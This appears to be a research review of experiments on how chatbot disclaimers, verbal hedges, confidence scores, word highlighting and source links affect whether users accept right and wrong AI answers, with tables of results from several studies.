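Trust was a poor guide to reliance here too. Students accepted fewer errors from the polite chatbot than from the neutral one, but their trust ratings for the two did not differ reliably. The participants came from a public university and the military academy at West Point. The cadets trusted the chatbot about 0.8 points less than the university students did on a ten-point scale, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

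Students with a chatbot also rated their own knowledge of the question topics higher than students without one did (about 2.7 against 1.9), even though the groups were assigned at random. They gave each rating before seeing the chatbot's answer to that question. However, they learned after every question whether they had got it right, and their higher scores may have led them to think they knew more than they did. People who overestimate their knowledge are less likely to look things up.

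### Buttons for checking an answer

A chatbot can also let users check an answer on the spot. Liao and Sundar divided participants among four versions of the health assistant. The first had no way to check answers, and the second displayed a small icon with a warning that the information might be incorrect. The third had a button that participants could press to check whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth required them to press the button before continuing.

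McVerry reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of the participants who had a choice pressed it. They may have been more doubtful from the start, so their lower trust doesn't prove that checking reduced it. The results from participants who had to press the button are better evidence because that group wasn't limited to people curious enough to press it.

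Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a button helped people tell true answers from false ones or only made them suspicious. To find out, the researchers would have had to include true answers and see whether people still believed them after checking. A verification tool should pass this test if it is accurate enough to find evidence for true answers and none for false ones.

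Yazan and colleagues found that people continued to rely on the chatbot even though they had tools for checking its answers. Whether they checked depended on the user, with some always checking and others never doing so. That is a problem for a general warning, because people who always check don't need it and people who never check may ignore it. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but this is a correlation, and careful people may both consult more sources and make better judgements.

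### What the notices say

In September 2023 ChatGPT displayed a notice that its output might contain "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and Nahar and colleagues based their warning on it. The later standard version reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that researchers have tested this version on medical students. In early 2026 the notice also suggested checking important information. The later notice is shorter and adds advice, but it no longer lists the things ChatGPT was likely to get wrong.

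Companies provide more detail in their legal documents. OpenAI's privacy policy explains that ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next, which may not be the most accurate ones, according to *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Anthropic's terms for Claude warn that an answer can be significantly wrong even when its detail makes it look right, according to the same site. This is one of the more useful warnings because it tells readers not to treat detail as evidence of accuracy, but it appears in the terms of service, where someone reading an answer is unlikely to see it.

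According to TechSpot, Microsoft warns in its terms for Copilot that the assistant "can make mistakes", that it is for entertainment only and that people use it at their own risk. Taken literally, these terms conflict with much of Microsoft's advertising, which promotes Copilot as a tool for work.

None of these passages uses the word "hallucination", and ChatGPT's notice is close to the plain vocabulary that Pantsar and Fabry recommend. The word may do harm in newspapers and research papers, but replacing it would not improve a notice that already says "mistakes".

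In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, people gave low ratings to both "AI can make mistakes" and wording that included "inaccurate". They preferred phrases that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy" and "verify results". Kelley and colleagues advise companies to state clearly that AI can make mistakes, but not to repeat a vague warning with every prompt, because most users already know AI can be wrong. Their results show which notices people like, but a popular notice may still have no effect on how often people check answers.

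### Does a warning improve discrimination or only raise suspicion?

Nahar and colleagues assigned 212 of their 419 participants to see a warning and the other 207 to see none. The warning, "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", appeared with all 18 answers. Otherwise the two groups saw identical material. The table shows the average accuracy ratings and the share of errors that participants identified.

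| Type of answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Errors identified without warning | Errors identified with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Glaringly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer but left ratings of true ones almost unchanged. If it had only made people suspicious, ratings of true answers should have fallen too, and they had plenty of room to fall on a five-point scale. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.1 of a point for the difference in ratings of true answers, so any fall was probably smaller than that. The gap between ratings of true and subtly false answers widened from 0.69 to 0.87 points, so the warning did help people tell them apart.

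The effect was still small. Out of 100 subtle errors, people with the warning would identify about six or seven more than people without it, and would miss 68. People with the warning rated the subtly false answers 3.13 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale, so they thought these answers were more accurate than not.

The warning was identical on every answer, but it still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, most likely because it made them use knowledge they already had. Someone who half-remembers that the sun looks white from space may accept the answer "pale violet" when reading quickly and reject it when reading carefully. Nahar and colleagues note that greater motivation can't help people who lack the necessary knowledge, and that their participants may have been better than the general population at telling truth from falsehood.

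The questions were easy enough for this to work, since participants correctly recognised 72% of the true answers. The Theta experiment by Chen and colleagues used much harder questions, on which people agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with right ones. A warning on those questions might well have lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, because readers would have had little basis for deciding which answers to doubt. This matters for everyday use because people often ask chatbots about things they do not know.

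Other features of the experiment could make the warning look more or less effective than it would be under a real chat box. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so readers who took the warning seriously soon found examples that confirmed it. With a chatbot that is usually right, they might check several answers, find nothing wrong and stop checking. The participants also saw the warning for only about 15 minutes, whereas a regular ChatGPT user may have seen its notice thousands of times. On the other hand, the experiment asked both groups to judge accuracy, which may have made the people without a warning unusually alert and reduced the difference between the groups.

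The warning changed participants' ratings of the answers more than what they did with them. Participants could press buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. Those who saw the warning disliked more of the false answers, but it had no reliable effect on liking or sharing. Participants shared few answers of any kind (between 11% and 15%), so there was little sharing for a warning to prevent.

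Other research gives no reason to expect a larger effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews work on chatbots that represent an employer, hospital, bank or public agency. It covers several tests of general warnings or disclaimers, which measured outcomes such as medical students' use of diagnostic advice, people's beliefs about misinformation, and reliance on answers to law-school admission questions. The warnings had weak and mixed effects, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

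TechRepublic adds that the review separates doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result. A warning can succeed at the first step and fail at any of the others. For example, a patient may doubt a hospital chatbot's advice about a medicine, search for confirmation, find a page that repeats the error and take the medicine anyway. Most studies measured reliance and few measured doubt or checking directly, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed. Official chatbots may also be harder to doubt, because people may assume that the organisation has approved the answers.

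### What a notice that never changes can do

In the earlier example, a chatbot answered 100 questions and got 20 wrong. If a notice appears under all 100 answers, the chance that any given answer is wrong is still 20%. The notice would be informative only if it appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose it appeared with 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. An answer with the notice would then have a 65% chance of being wrong (15 out of 23), and an answer without it about a 6% chance (5 out of 77).

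Newcomers can at least learn from a fixed notice that errors happen. This is valuable for anyone who assumed that a computer's answers were always right, and in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, some respondents didn't think that generative AI makes mistakes even sometimes. But "can make mistakes" is equally true of a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 answers and one that is wrong half the time. Because many companies use similar language, the notice also doesn't help people choose between chatbots. A notice that gave an error rate for a particular kind of question would be more informative, if the company measured the rate honestly and kept it up to date.

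The notice can also lead people to check more answers, which is probably its most useful potential effect. Suppose User A normally looks up 10 of the chatbot's 100 answers, chosen at random, and accepts the rest. On average, two of those 10 will be wrong. If a notice persuades User A to look up 30, and looking things up always gives the right answer, User A will catch six errors on average and won't reject any right answers. That improves calibration even though the notice doesn't identify which answers to check. However, User A has to do 20 more searches, 16 of them on answers that were right. The extra work may be worthwhile for a visa rule, but hardly for a restaurant recommendation.

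It is uncertain whether general warnings prompt users to check answers. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not lower trust by itself, although users could check an answer without trusting the chatbot less. Pak and colleagues doubt that people can rely on remembering to be vigilant, as they must with a fixed notice. A button for checking beside the answer would depend less on memory, and a compulsory check would not depend on it at all, but having to check every answer would remove much of the convenience that leads people to use a chatbot.

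A warning's position also matters, because a warning can't change what people do if they don't see it. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify information. But Gregory reported in the *Guardian* article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays down these warnings on medical advice.

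A notice may also protect the company that displays it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's wording on legal advice as part of an effort to limit its liability. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts for people who asked. Companies therefore have a reason to keep a notice even if it has no effect on users, so the presence of notices on nearly every chatbot is not evidence that they work. Limiting liability also favours wording broad enough to cover every possible error, though users would learn more from a short list of likely ones.

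In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed warnings that depend on the question. In one of his mock-ups, a user asks ChatGPT for court cases to cite in a legal brief. The software around the model shows a warning above the answer that ChatGPT is very likely to invent realistic cases. The warning is visibly separate from the chatbot's own words.

This design gives users' trust in a chatbot some of the specificity that Lee and See recommended. If a chatbot were wrong in half of its answers about court cases and 5% of its other answers, a warning that appeared only for court cases would show users where checking is worth the effort. But it would not identify which five of a lawyer's ten citations were made up. To do that, the signal would have to vary from one answer to the next, as a hedge inside an answer can.

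## Does a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" reduce over-reliance?

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" can reduce over-reliance, but the effect is modest and depends on which answers are hedged. In the main experiment, people who saw hedges on half of an AI's answers accepted fewer of its wrong answers and about as many of its right ones. However, they were no more accurate than people who had no AI. A later experiment found that badly placed hedges made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

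The term "hedge" comes from linguistics. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that hedges can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains. Chatbot researchers mostly use the word for expressions of doubt, and some use "strengtheners" for expressions of certainty, such as "definitely".

### An experiment with medical questions

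Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. One asked whether spironolactone is an approved drug for acne in the United States (it isn't). Participants could use any source they liked. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They assigned participants at random to four groups:

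- 114 people had no AI.
- 104 people saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, without hedges.
- 92 people saw the same answers, half of them with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
- 94 people saw the same answers, half of them with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The eight answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources, and four were wrong. The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of an answer, which made the answer slightly less direct as well as less certain. The rest of the text stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge for each participant, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. Everyone who saw the AI's answers had already read a warning that the answers might be wrong even when they sounded convincing, so the experiment tested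 what hedges add to a general warning.

The table shows the main results. The percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, so they do not exactly match simple averages.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
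| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Used their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in their own answer (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

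Compared with the group that saw no hedges, the group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers, was less willing to depend on it and got more questions right. All four differences were statistically significant. The group that saw impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from the unhedged group on any of these measures. Beliefs about the AI's trustworthiness barely changed in either hedged group, so the change in reliance would not have shown up in a questionnaire about those beliefs alone.

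People's confidence in their answers was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who saw the AI's answers without hedges got the fewest questions right but were about as confident as everyone else. They were also slower than people who had no AI. A more accurate AI might have helped them more.

The evidence that hedges led people to check answers is mixed. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, but hedges did not make them more likely to click the links in the answer. People in the three AI groups clicked a link for only 31–35% of answers, but said they had read the linked sources for 64–72%. Some may have read only the titles, and one participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Habits seemed to matter more than hedges, as Yazan and colleagues also found with fact-checking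 tools. In the impersonal group, 50 of 94 people never clicked a link and 17 clicked one for every question.

### Which answers did people stop accepting?

In an unplanned analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table restates their results as rates of agreement with the AI. People without AI never saw its answers, so their rates are how often they reached the same answer on their own.

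| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

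Within each group, hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. First-person hedges lowered acceptance by 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3.0 points for right ones, and impersonal hedges lowered it by 15.2 and 11.7 points. Both kinds therefore improved calibration slightly, but the improvements could be due to chance. Even with a first-person hedge, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

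The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't show which answers were wrong. They probably helped the way a general warning can, by prompting people to look things up.

The first-person hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without a hedge. People in that group accepted 56% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. A few hedges may have made them more careful with all the AI's answers, though the difference could be due to chance. The impersonal group accepted 67% of unhedged wrong answers, the same as people who saw no hedges. For wrong answers, then, that group showed no sign of the opposite effect, which a designer might worry about, where people who get used to hedges treat an answer without one as guaranteed.

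If the AI were more accurate, say right 80% of the time, and people accepted its answers at the same rates, a random hedge in the first-person group would slightly reduce the share of correct final answers, from 82.5% to 81.8%. In the impersonal group, a hedge would reduce it from 82.4% to 76.1%, because the right answers that people rejected would outnumber the errors they caught. Averaged over hedged and unhedged answers, both groups (82% and 79%) would still do better than people who saw no hedges (77%). But that benefit would come from the extra care people took with unhedged answers, which is the less certain part of the result.

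### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group ("I'm not sure, but"), 21% attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group ("It's not clear"). The impersonal group more often mentioned a hard question or conflicting and unreliable information (52%, compared with 41%). This could explain why the first-person wording reduced reliance more. If only the AI is unsure, someone else may know the answer, so it is worth checking other sources. "It's not clear" can suggest that nobody knows, in which case the AI's guess may seem as good as any.

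Their other explanation is that first-person messages engage people more, which strengthens a warning's effect. This is less convincing because it could have explained the opposite result equally well. Marketing research by Oba and Berger, which inspired the medical experiment's design, found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made the AI's answers less persuasive.

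The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is also weaker than it first appears. First-person hedges differed reliably from no hedges and impersonal hedges did not, but this doesn't establish that the two kinds differ from each other. In a direct comparison, they differed reliably only in their effect on willingness to depend on the AI. Within the groups, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more (from 85% to 71%) than the first-person hedge did (from 80% to 73%). The hedges also differed in more than their pronouns. Some first-person hedges included "I would guess", while the impersonal ones always used "it seems like". A guess sounds less certain, so part of the first-person hedges' effect may come from expressing more doubt.

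Even so, the experiment suggests that first-person, human-like wording does not always increase trust. People who saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI less often and were less willing to depend on it. They also did not rate it as more human-like (3.00 out of five, against 3.07 without hedges). Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style raised trust in a health assistant, but being friendly is different from admitting doubt, even if both sound human. The medical experiment did not test first-person expressions of confidence, such as "I'm sure", which Kim and colleagues warn could increase over-reliance.

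### Hedges on the right answers and hedges on the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) later compared hedges placed by someone who knew the answers with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses one from 24 similar pieces. The person cannot see the AI's choice, and the AI might reply only that it had placed the piece at the top left. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom judged the AI's moves from the person's position. They could accept a move, change it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

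| What participants read | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The description, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

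The description of the piece accounts for half of the drop highlighted in the paper's summary, in which acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78% to 36%. The fair comparison for hedges is between the second and third rows. Well-placed hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points and of right moves by only five. Participants who read these hedges could tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as a separate group that could see the AI's board.

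No chatbot could place hedges this way, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. When they used the model's own uncertainty to place the hedges instead, acceptance of right moves fell by 19 points and acceptance of wrong moves fell by only seven. People would have made better decisions with the description alone. On these moves, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors.

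Random hedges did slightly more good than harm in the medical experiment, but equally uninformative hedges did surprisingly large harm in the puzzle experiment. One difference is that the puzzle participants had no search engine, so if they doubted a move, they could only ask about it or change it. Asking the AI to verify a move counted as not accepting it, so some participants who didn't accept a right move may have only asked another question, not made a mistake. Participants were also reporting what they would do in a recorded exchange, and never saw what happened next.

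Here too, the hedges affected how people responded to unhedged moves. In the group with well-placed hedges, none of the correct moves were hedged, but people still accepted slightly fewer of them. Participants' average rating of how confident the AI sounded also fell from 86 out of 100 to 59, although only about a third of the moves seem to have been hedged. For the average to fall that far without any change in the ratings of unhedged moves, people would have had to rate the hedged ones close to zero.

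Accuracy in the medical experiment rose from 64% to 73% with first-person hedges, so Poelitz and colleagues are incorrect when they say that its hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Both experiments indicate that a hedge can reduce over-reliance, but their results conflict on how many right answers people reject when a hedge gives no useful information.

### Strong and weak hedges

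Chatbot designers have to choose how much doubt to express, since "possibly" expresses more doubt than "probably". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) sorts wording into three levels, which are hedged (words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems"), neutral ("likely" and "suggests") and confident ("definitely" and "without doubt"). It cites earlier research in which hedges lowered trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers.

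Xu and colleagues (2025), cited in Rathi and colleagues' work on languages, found that trust was higher when a language model expressed a medium level of uncertainty. Users may take a moderate hedge as a sign of honesty but a stronger one as a sign of incompetence. If so, hedging could make an unreliable chatbot more persuasive. Kim and colleagues also raise this risk, warning that someone spreading misinformation could add hedges on purpose.

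A chatbot that never expresses doubt may seem sure of everything, even if it avoids words like "definitely". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions relied on nearly 90% of an AI agent's answers when these contained words expressing certainty. They also relied on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, apparently because they took these to be certain too.

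### Other languages, ages and voices

The medical experiment was conducted only in English with US participants, and people may read the same hedge differently in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both languages, each with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

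Hedges had similar effects in French, German and English. In Japanese, people were more likely to rely on an answer with any marker of confidence or doubt than they were in English. The same people answered in both languages, so the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general. It probably arises because Japanese speakers hedge all the time, often out of politeness, which makes a hedge a poor signal of doubt. When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o used weak markers 59% of the time in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English.

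Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese speakers face a higher risk of over-reliance than English speakers, about 1.6 times as high with GPT-4o. They multiply how often an answer with a strengthener is wrong (15% in Japanese, 11% in English) by how often people rely on such answers (79% and 66%). But this covers only answers with strengtheners, which are less common in Japanese. The overall risk also depends on how often each kind of answer appears and how often people accept hedged answers that are wrong. The experiment shows that hedges have less effect in Japanese, but it doesn't show that Japanese speakers accept more errors overall.

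*Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes research by Sabbagh and Baldwin in which children learned fewer new words from a speaker who hedged. This caution makes sense if the speaker may be wrong, but it also means children learn less from a hedging speaker who is right. In another study, adults were less likely to repeat hedged details but more likely to remember them, perhaps because the hedge drew their attention. Users might therefore be less likely to repeat a chatbot's hedged error but still remember it. The listeners in these studies heard human speakers, however, and may respond differently to a chatbot.

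In a spoken answer, the voice can reinforce or undermine a hedge. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) notes that pitch, speed and pauses can all convey uncertainty, and that listeners tend to find faster speech more credible and confident. A voice assistant that says "I'm not sure, but" as briskly as the rest of its answer may give listeners conflicting cues. The paper calls speech a relatively understudied way to communicate uncertainty, so results from studies of written hedges may not apply to spoken ones.

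### Hedges combined with sources

A hedge is more useful if it leads people to open a source, and one small test suggests that it can. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people trivia questions with a chatbot's answers. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half linked to an unrelated page instead of a supporting one. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

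The medical experiment found no such increase in clicks, possibly because its participants could search the internet instead, whereas Sohn and colleagues did not allow outside searches. With six people, though, the result could easily reflect the habits of one or two of them.

Some of the pilot's figures are also hard to reconcile. Together they imply that people who did not open the source accepted about 62% of answers with a supporting source and nearly all of those with an unrelated one, even though they had not seen the page behind the link. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues report acceptance by whether the source matched the answer, not by whether the answer was correct. The pilot therefore does not show whether hedges helped people reject the wrong answers in particular.

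### What hedges cost users

The clearest drawback of hedging is that people reject more right answers. In the puzzle experiment, they accepted five fewer right moves in every 100 when the hedges were well placed, and 19 fewer when they were poorly placed. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the stakes, as it does with general warnings.

Hedges also take up time and can annoy people. In the medical experiment, the impersonal group spent 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes on the others. One person in the first-person group complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers". That group was also less willing to depend on the AI, which may be bad for the company that makes it but was reasonable for users, since half of the AI's answers were wrong.

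Lower trust can also appear over several days of real use. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a field study of gig drivers using a tool that estimated their earnings. In a daily survey, drivers who saw only a range of likely earnings rated their trust in the tool at 3.52 on average, compared with 2.77 for drivers who also saw hedges. The paper suggests that hedges may have made the tool's errors more noticeable. But drivers who lost trust in the unhedged version may have dropped out instead of reporting low scores, which would inflate that version's average. The tool was also not a chatbot, and trust scores do not measure whether drivers made better decisions.

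People do not necessarily learn to ignore hedges after seeing them repeatedly. In one part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, the agent's expressions of confidence and doubt accurately tracked whether it was right. Early on, participants relied on 94% of its confident answers and 7% of its hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and nearly 1%. Their accuracy averaged 97%, although they were unlikely to know the answers themselves. This is close to perfectly calibrated reliance, but it required signals far more accurate than the model's own uncertainty in the puzzle experiment.

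When the agent was overconfident, participants relied on its confident wrong answers 73% of the time on average. Their performance remained worse even after the agent had expressed its confidence accurately again for several rounds. An update that makes a chatbot hedge well may therefore not help at once, because users have already learned how to interpret the old version.

Hedges are also less useful when a chatbot attaches them to many correct answers. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and hedges all 20, but also hedges 70 of the 80 right ones. A hedged answer then has a 22% chance of being wrong, barely more than the 20% for answers overall. A user would have to do 90 searches to catch all 20 errors, and most people would probably stop long before that. The Japanese results fit this prediction, since hedges had less effect in a language where people meet them more often. But those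 results come from a single session, so they can't show whether people gradually start to ignore a particular chatbot's hedges.

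## Do confidence scores, highlighting and source links work better than hedges?

There is little evidence that confidence scores or highlighted words work better than hedges, and in some experiments they made matters worse. Source links have done better, and in one experiment they lowered acceptance of wrong answers and slightly raised acceptance of right ones. But most participants never opened a link, and in another experiment invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones.

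In principle, confidence scores, highlighting and source links can all give users more information than "I'm not sure" does. A percentage can show how much doubt there is, a highlight can show which words it applies to, and a link can lead to evidence from outside the model. Users benefit only if they understand the signal and respond to it sensibly.

### What "85% confident" means to users

For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a medicine's side effects. One reply had a high confidence rating and the next had a low one. The ratings took several forms, including a "high" or "low" label, a percentage (85% or 30%) and a phrase such as "reliable sources agree". The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence in at least four ways:

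- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between these meanings during a single interview, though each meaning calls for different behaviour. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims and is rated 85%. Under the first meaning, the answer has a 15% chance of being wrong. Under the second, one or two of the claims are wrong and the user should look for them. Under the third, the answer could match its source closely and still be false because the source is bad. Under the fourth, the user has nothing left to do. One interviewee took this last view of a very confident chatbot: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

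When a chatbot's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, 85% of the answers it scores at 85% are correct. Even then, the score could mislead someone who thinks it means the chatbot has checked its facts.

The interviewers also showed the same percentage labelled as "confidence", "reliability" and "certainty", but they report no result for this comparison. A result would have been useful, because the words plausibly suggest different things. "Certainty" sounds like a state of mind, while "85% reliable" sounds like a track record on similar questions.

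Most of the eight young people interviewed preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, particularly for health questions. One said he would want the figure for a drug to be 100%, which no chatbot can guarantee. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them. With so few interviewees, the study can show that users interpret confidence ratings in conflicting ways, but not how common each interpretation is.

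The same team surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and entertainment. Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

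### High and low ratings on right and wrong answers

The team then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw the right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers included watering the plant every day and a starting dose five times too high. Apart from a control group that saw only the answer, each participant saw one of five indicators:

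- a label under the answer that gave high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

The researchers assigned high and low ratings at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to have a high rating as a right one. The experiment measured how people respond to ratings, but it couldn't show whether ratings improve calibration, because someone who believed every high rating and doubted every low one would have done no better than chance.

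On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of five when they had high-confidence indicators and 3.62 when they had low-confidence ones. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. A random indicator therefore changed ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The wrong answers still scored closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate".

Before they learned whether the answer was right, people trusted chatbots with confidence labels or source icons most and those with percentages least. The differences were about 0.15 of a standard deviation. This doesn't show that labels are better than percentages, because half of the percentages were 30%, which may sound worse than "low". The source icons also had no low-confidence version. Higher average trust doesn't necessarily make an indicator better.

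After the researchers revealed the correct answer, the kind of indicator no longer made a reliable difference to trust, unsurprisingly, since participants no longer needed an estimate of whether the chatbot was right. Willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.6 out of five after a right answer and 1.8 after a wrong one. That is a much stronger reaction to an error than users reported in the surveys described earlier, but these participants were judging the chatbot on only one answer.

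Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the chatbot had expressed high confidence and by 0.41 when it had expressed low confidence. The researchers conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and suggest that conservative ratings may be safer. But some of the larger drop may occur because a high rating tends to raise trust at first, so trust can fall further without ending up lower. Conservative ratings would also have the same drawback as hedges that appear on many right answers.

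People thought the medical answers were less accurate overall, but the effect of a high or low confidence rating on perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between topics. This offers little support for the researchers' suggestion that confidence indicators had weaker effects on the medical question, where people said they wanted them most.

### A score for the answer, its steps or its words

A single rating cannot show that the first half of an answer is sound and the second half doubtful. In an experiment with medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed ratings would help. One group of 48 people saw answers with no uncertainty information, and three other groups of 48 saw the same answers with different displays.

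The first display was a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the researchers got by asking the model. The second was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third shaded the background of individual words in red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability while writing. A word with a probability of 30% counted as 70% uncertain.

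The shaded words made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. The shading reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance by almost the same amount, so people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues think marking doubtful words can increase agreement because detailed cues reassure people. Words with little or no shading may seem to have been checked. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth. A model choosing between "large" and "big" may give each a fairly low probability although either would be correct, yet give a high probability to every word of a popular myth. Highlighting based on these probabilities could mark a harmless adjective in red and leave the false claim unmarked.

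The score for the whole answer did not help either. Agreement with right answers fell to 76.6% and agreement with wrong ones rose to 55.1%, although changes of this size could easily be due to chance. People who saw this score were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no score.

The diagram hardly affected agreement, but people who saw it clicked links about 43% less often and did about 28% fewer searches than the group without scores. One participant explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram contained arguments as well as scores, so either could have made people feel they had checked enough. Checking less did not reliably reduce accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. But these were hard questions, and people who searched carefully still got many of them wrong. Checking less would probably do more harm on a visa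 question that an official website can settle.

The scores may have given participants little useful information. Villavicencio and colleagues chose a mix of answers with high and low uncertainty and did not correct for the model's overconfidence. More accurate scores could have produced better results.

### Highlighted words and a plain reminder

Highlighting had the opposite effect on agreement in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave an answer, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was good about half the time.

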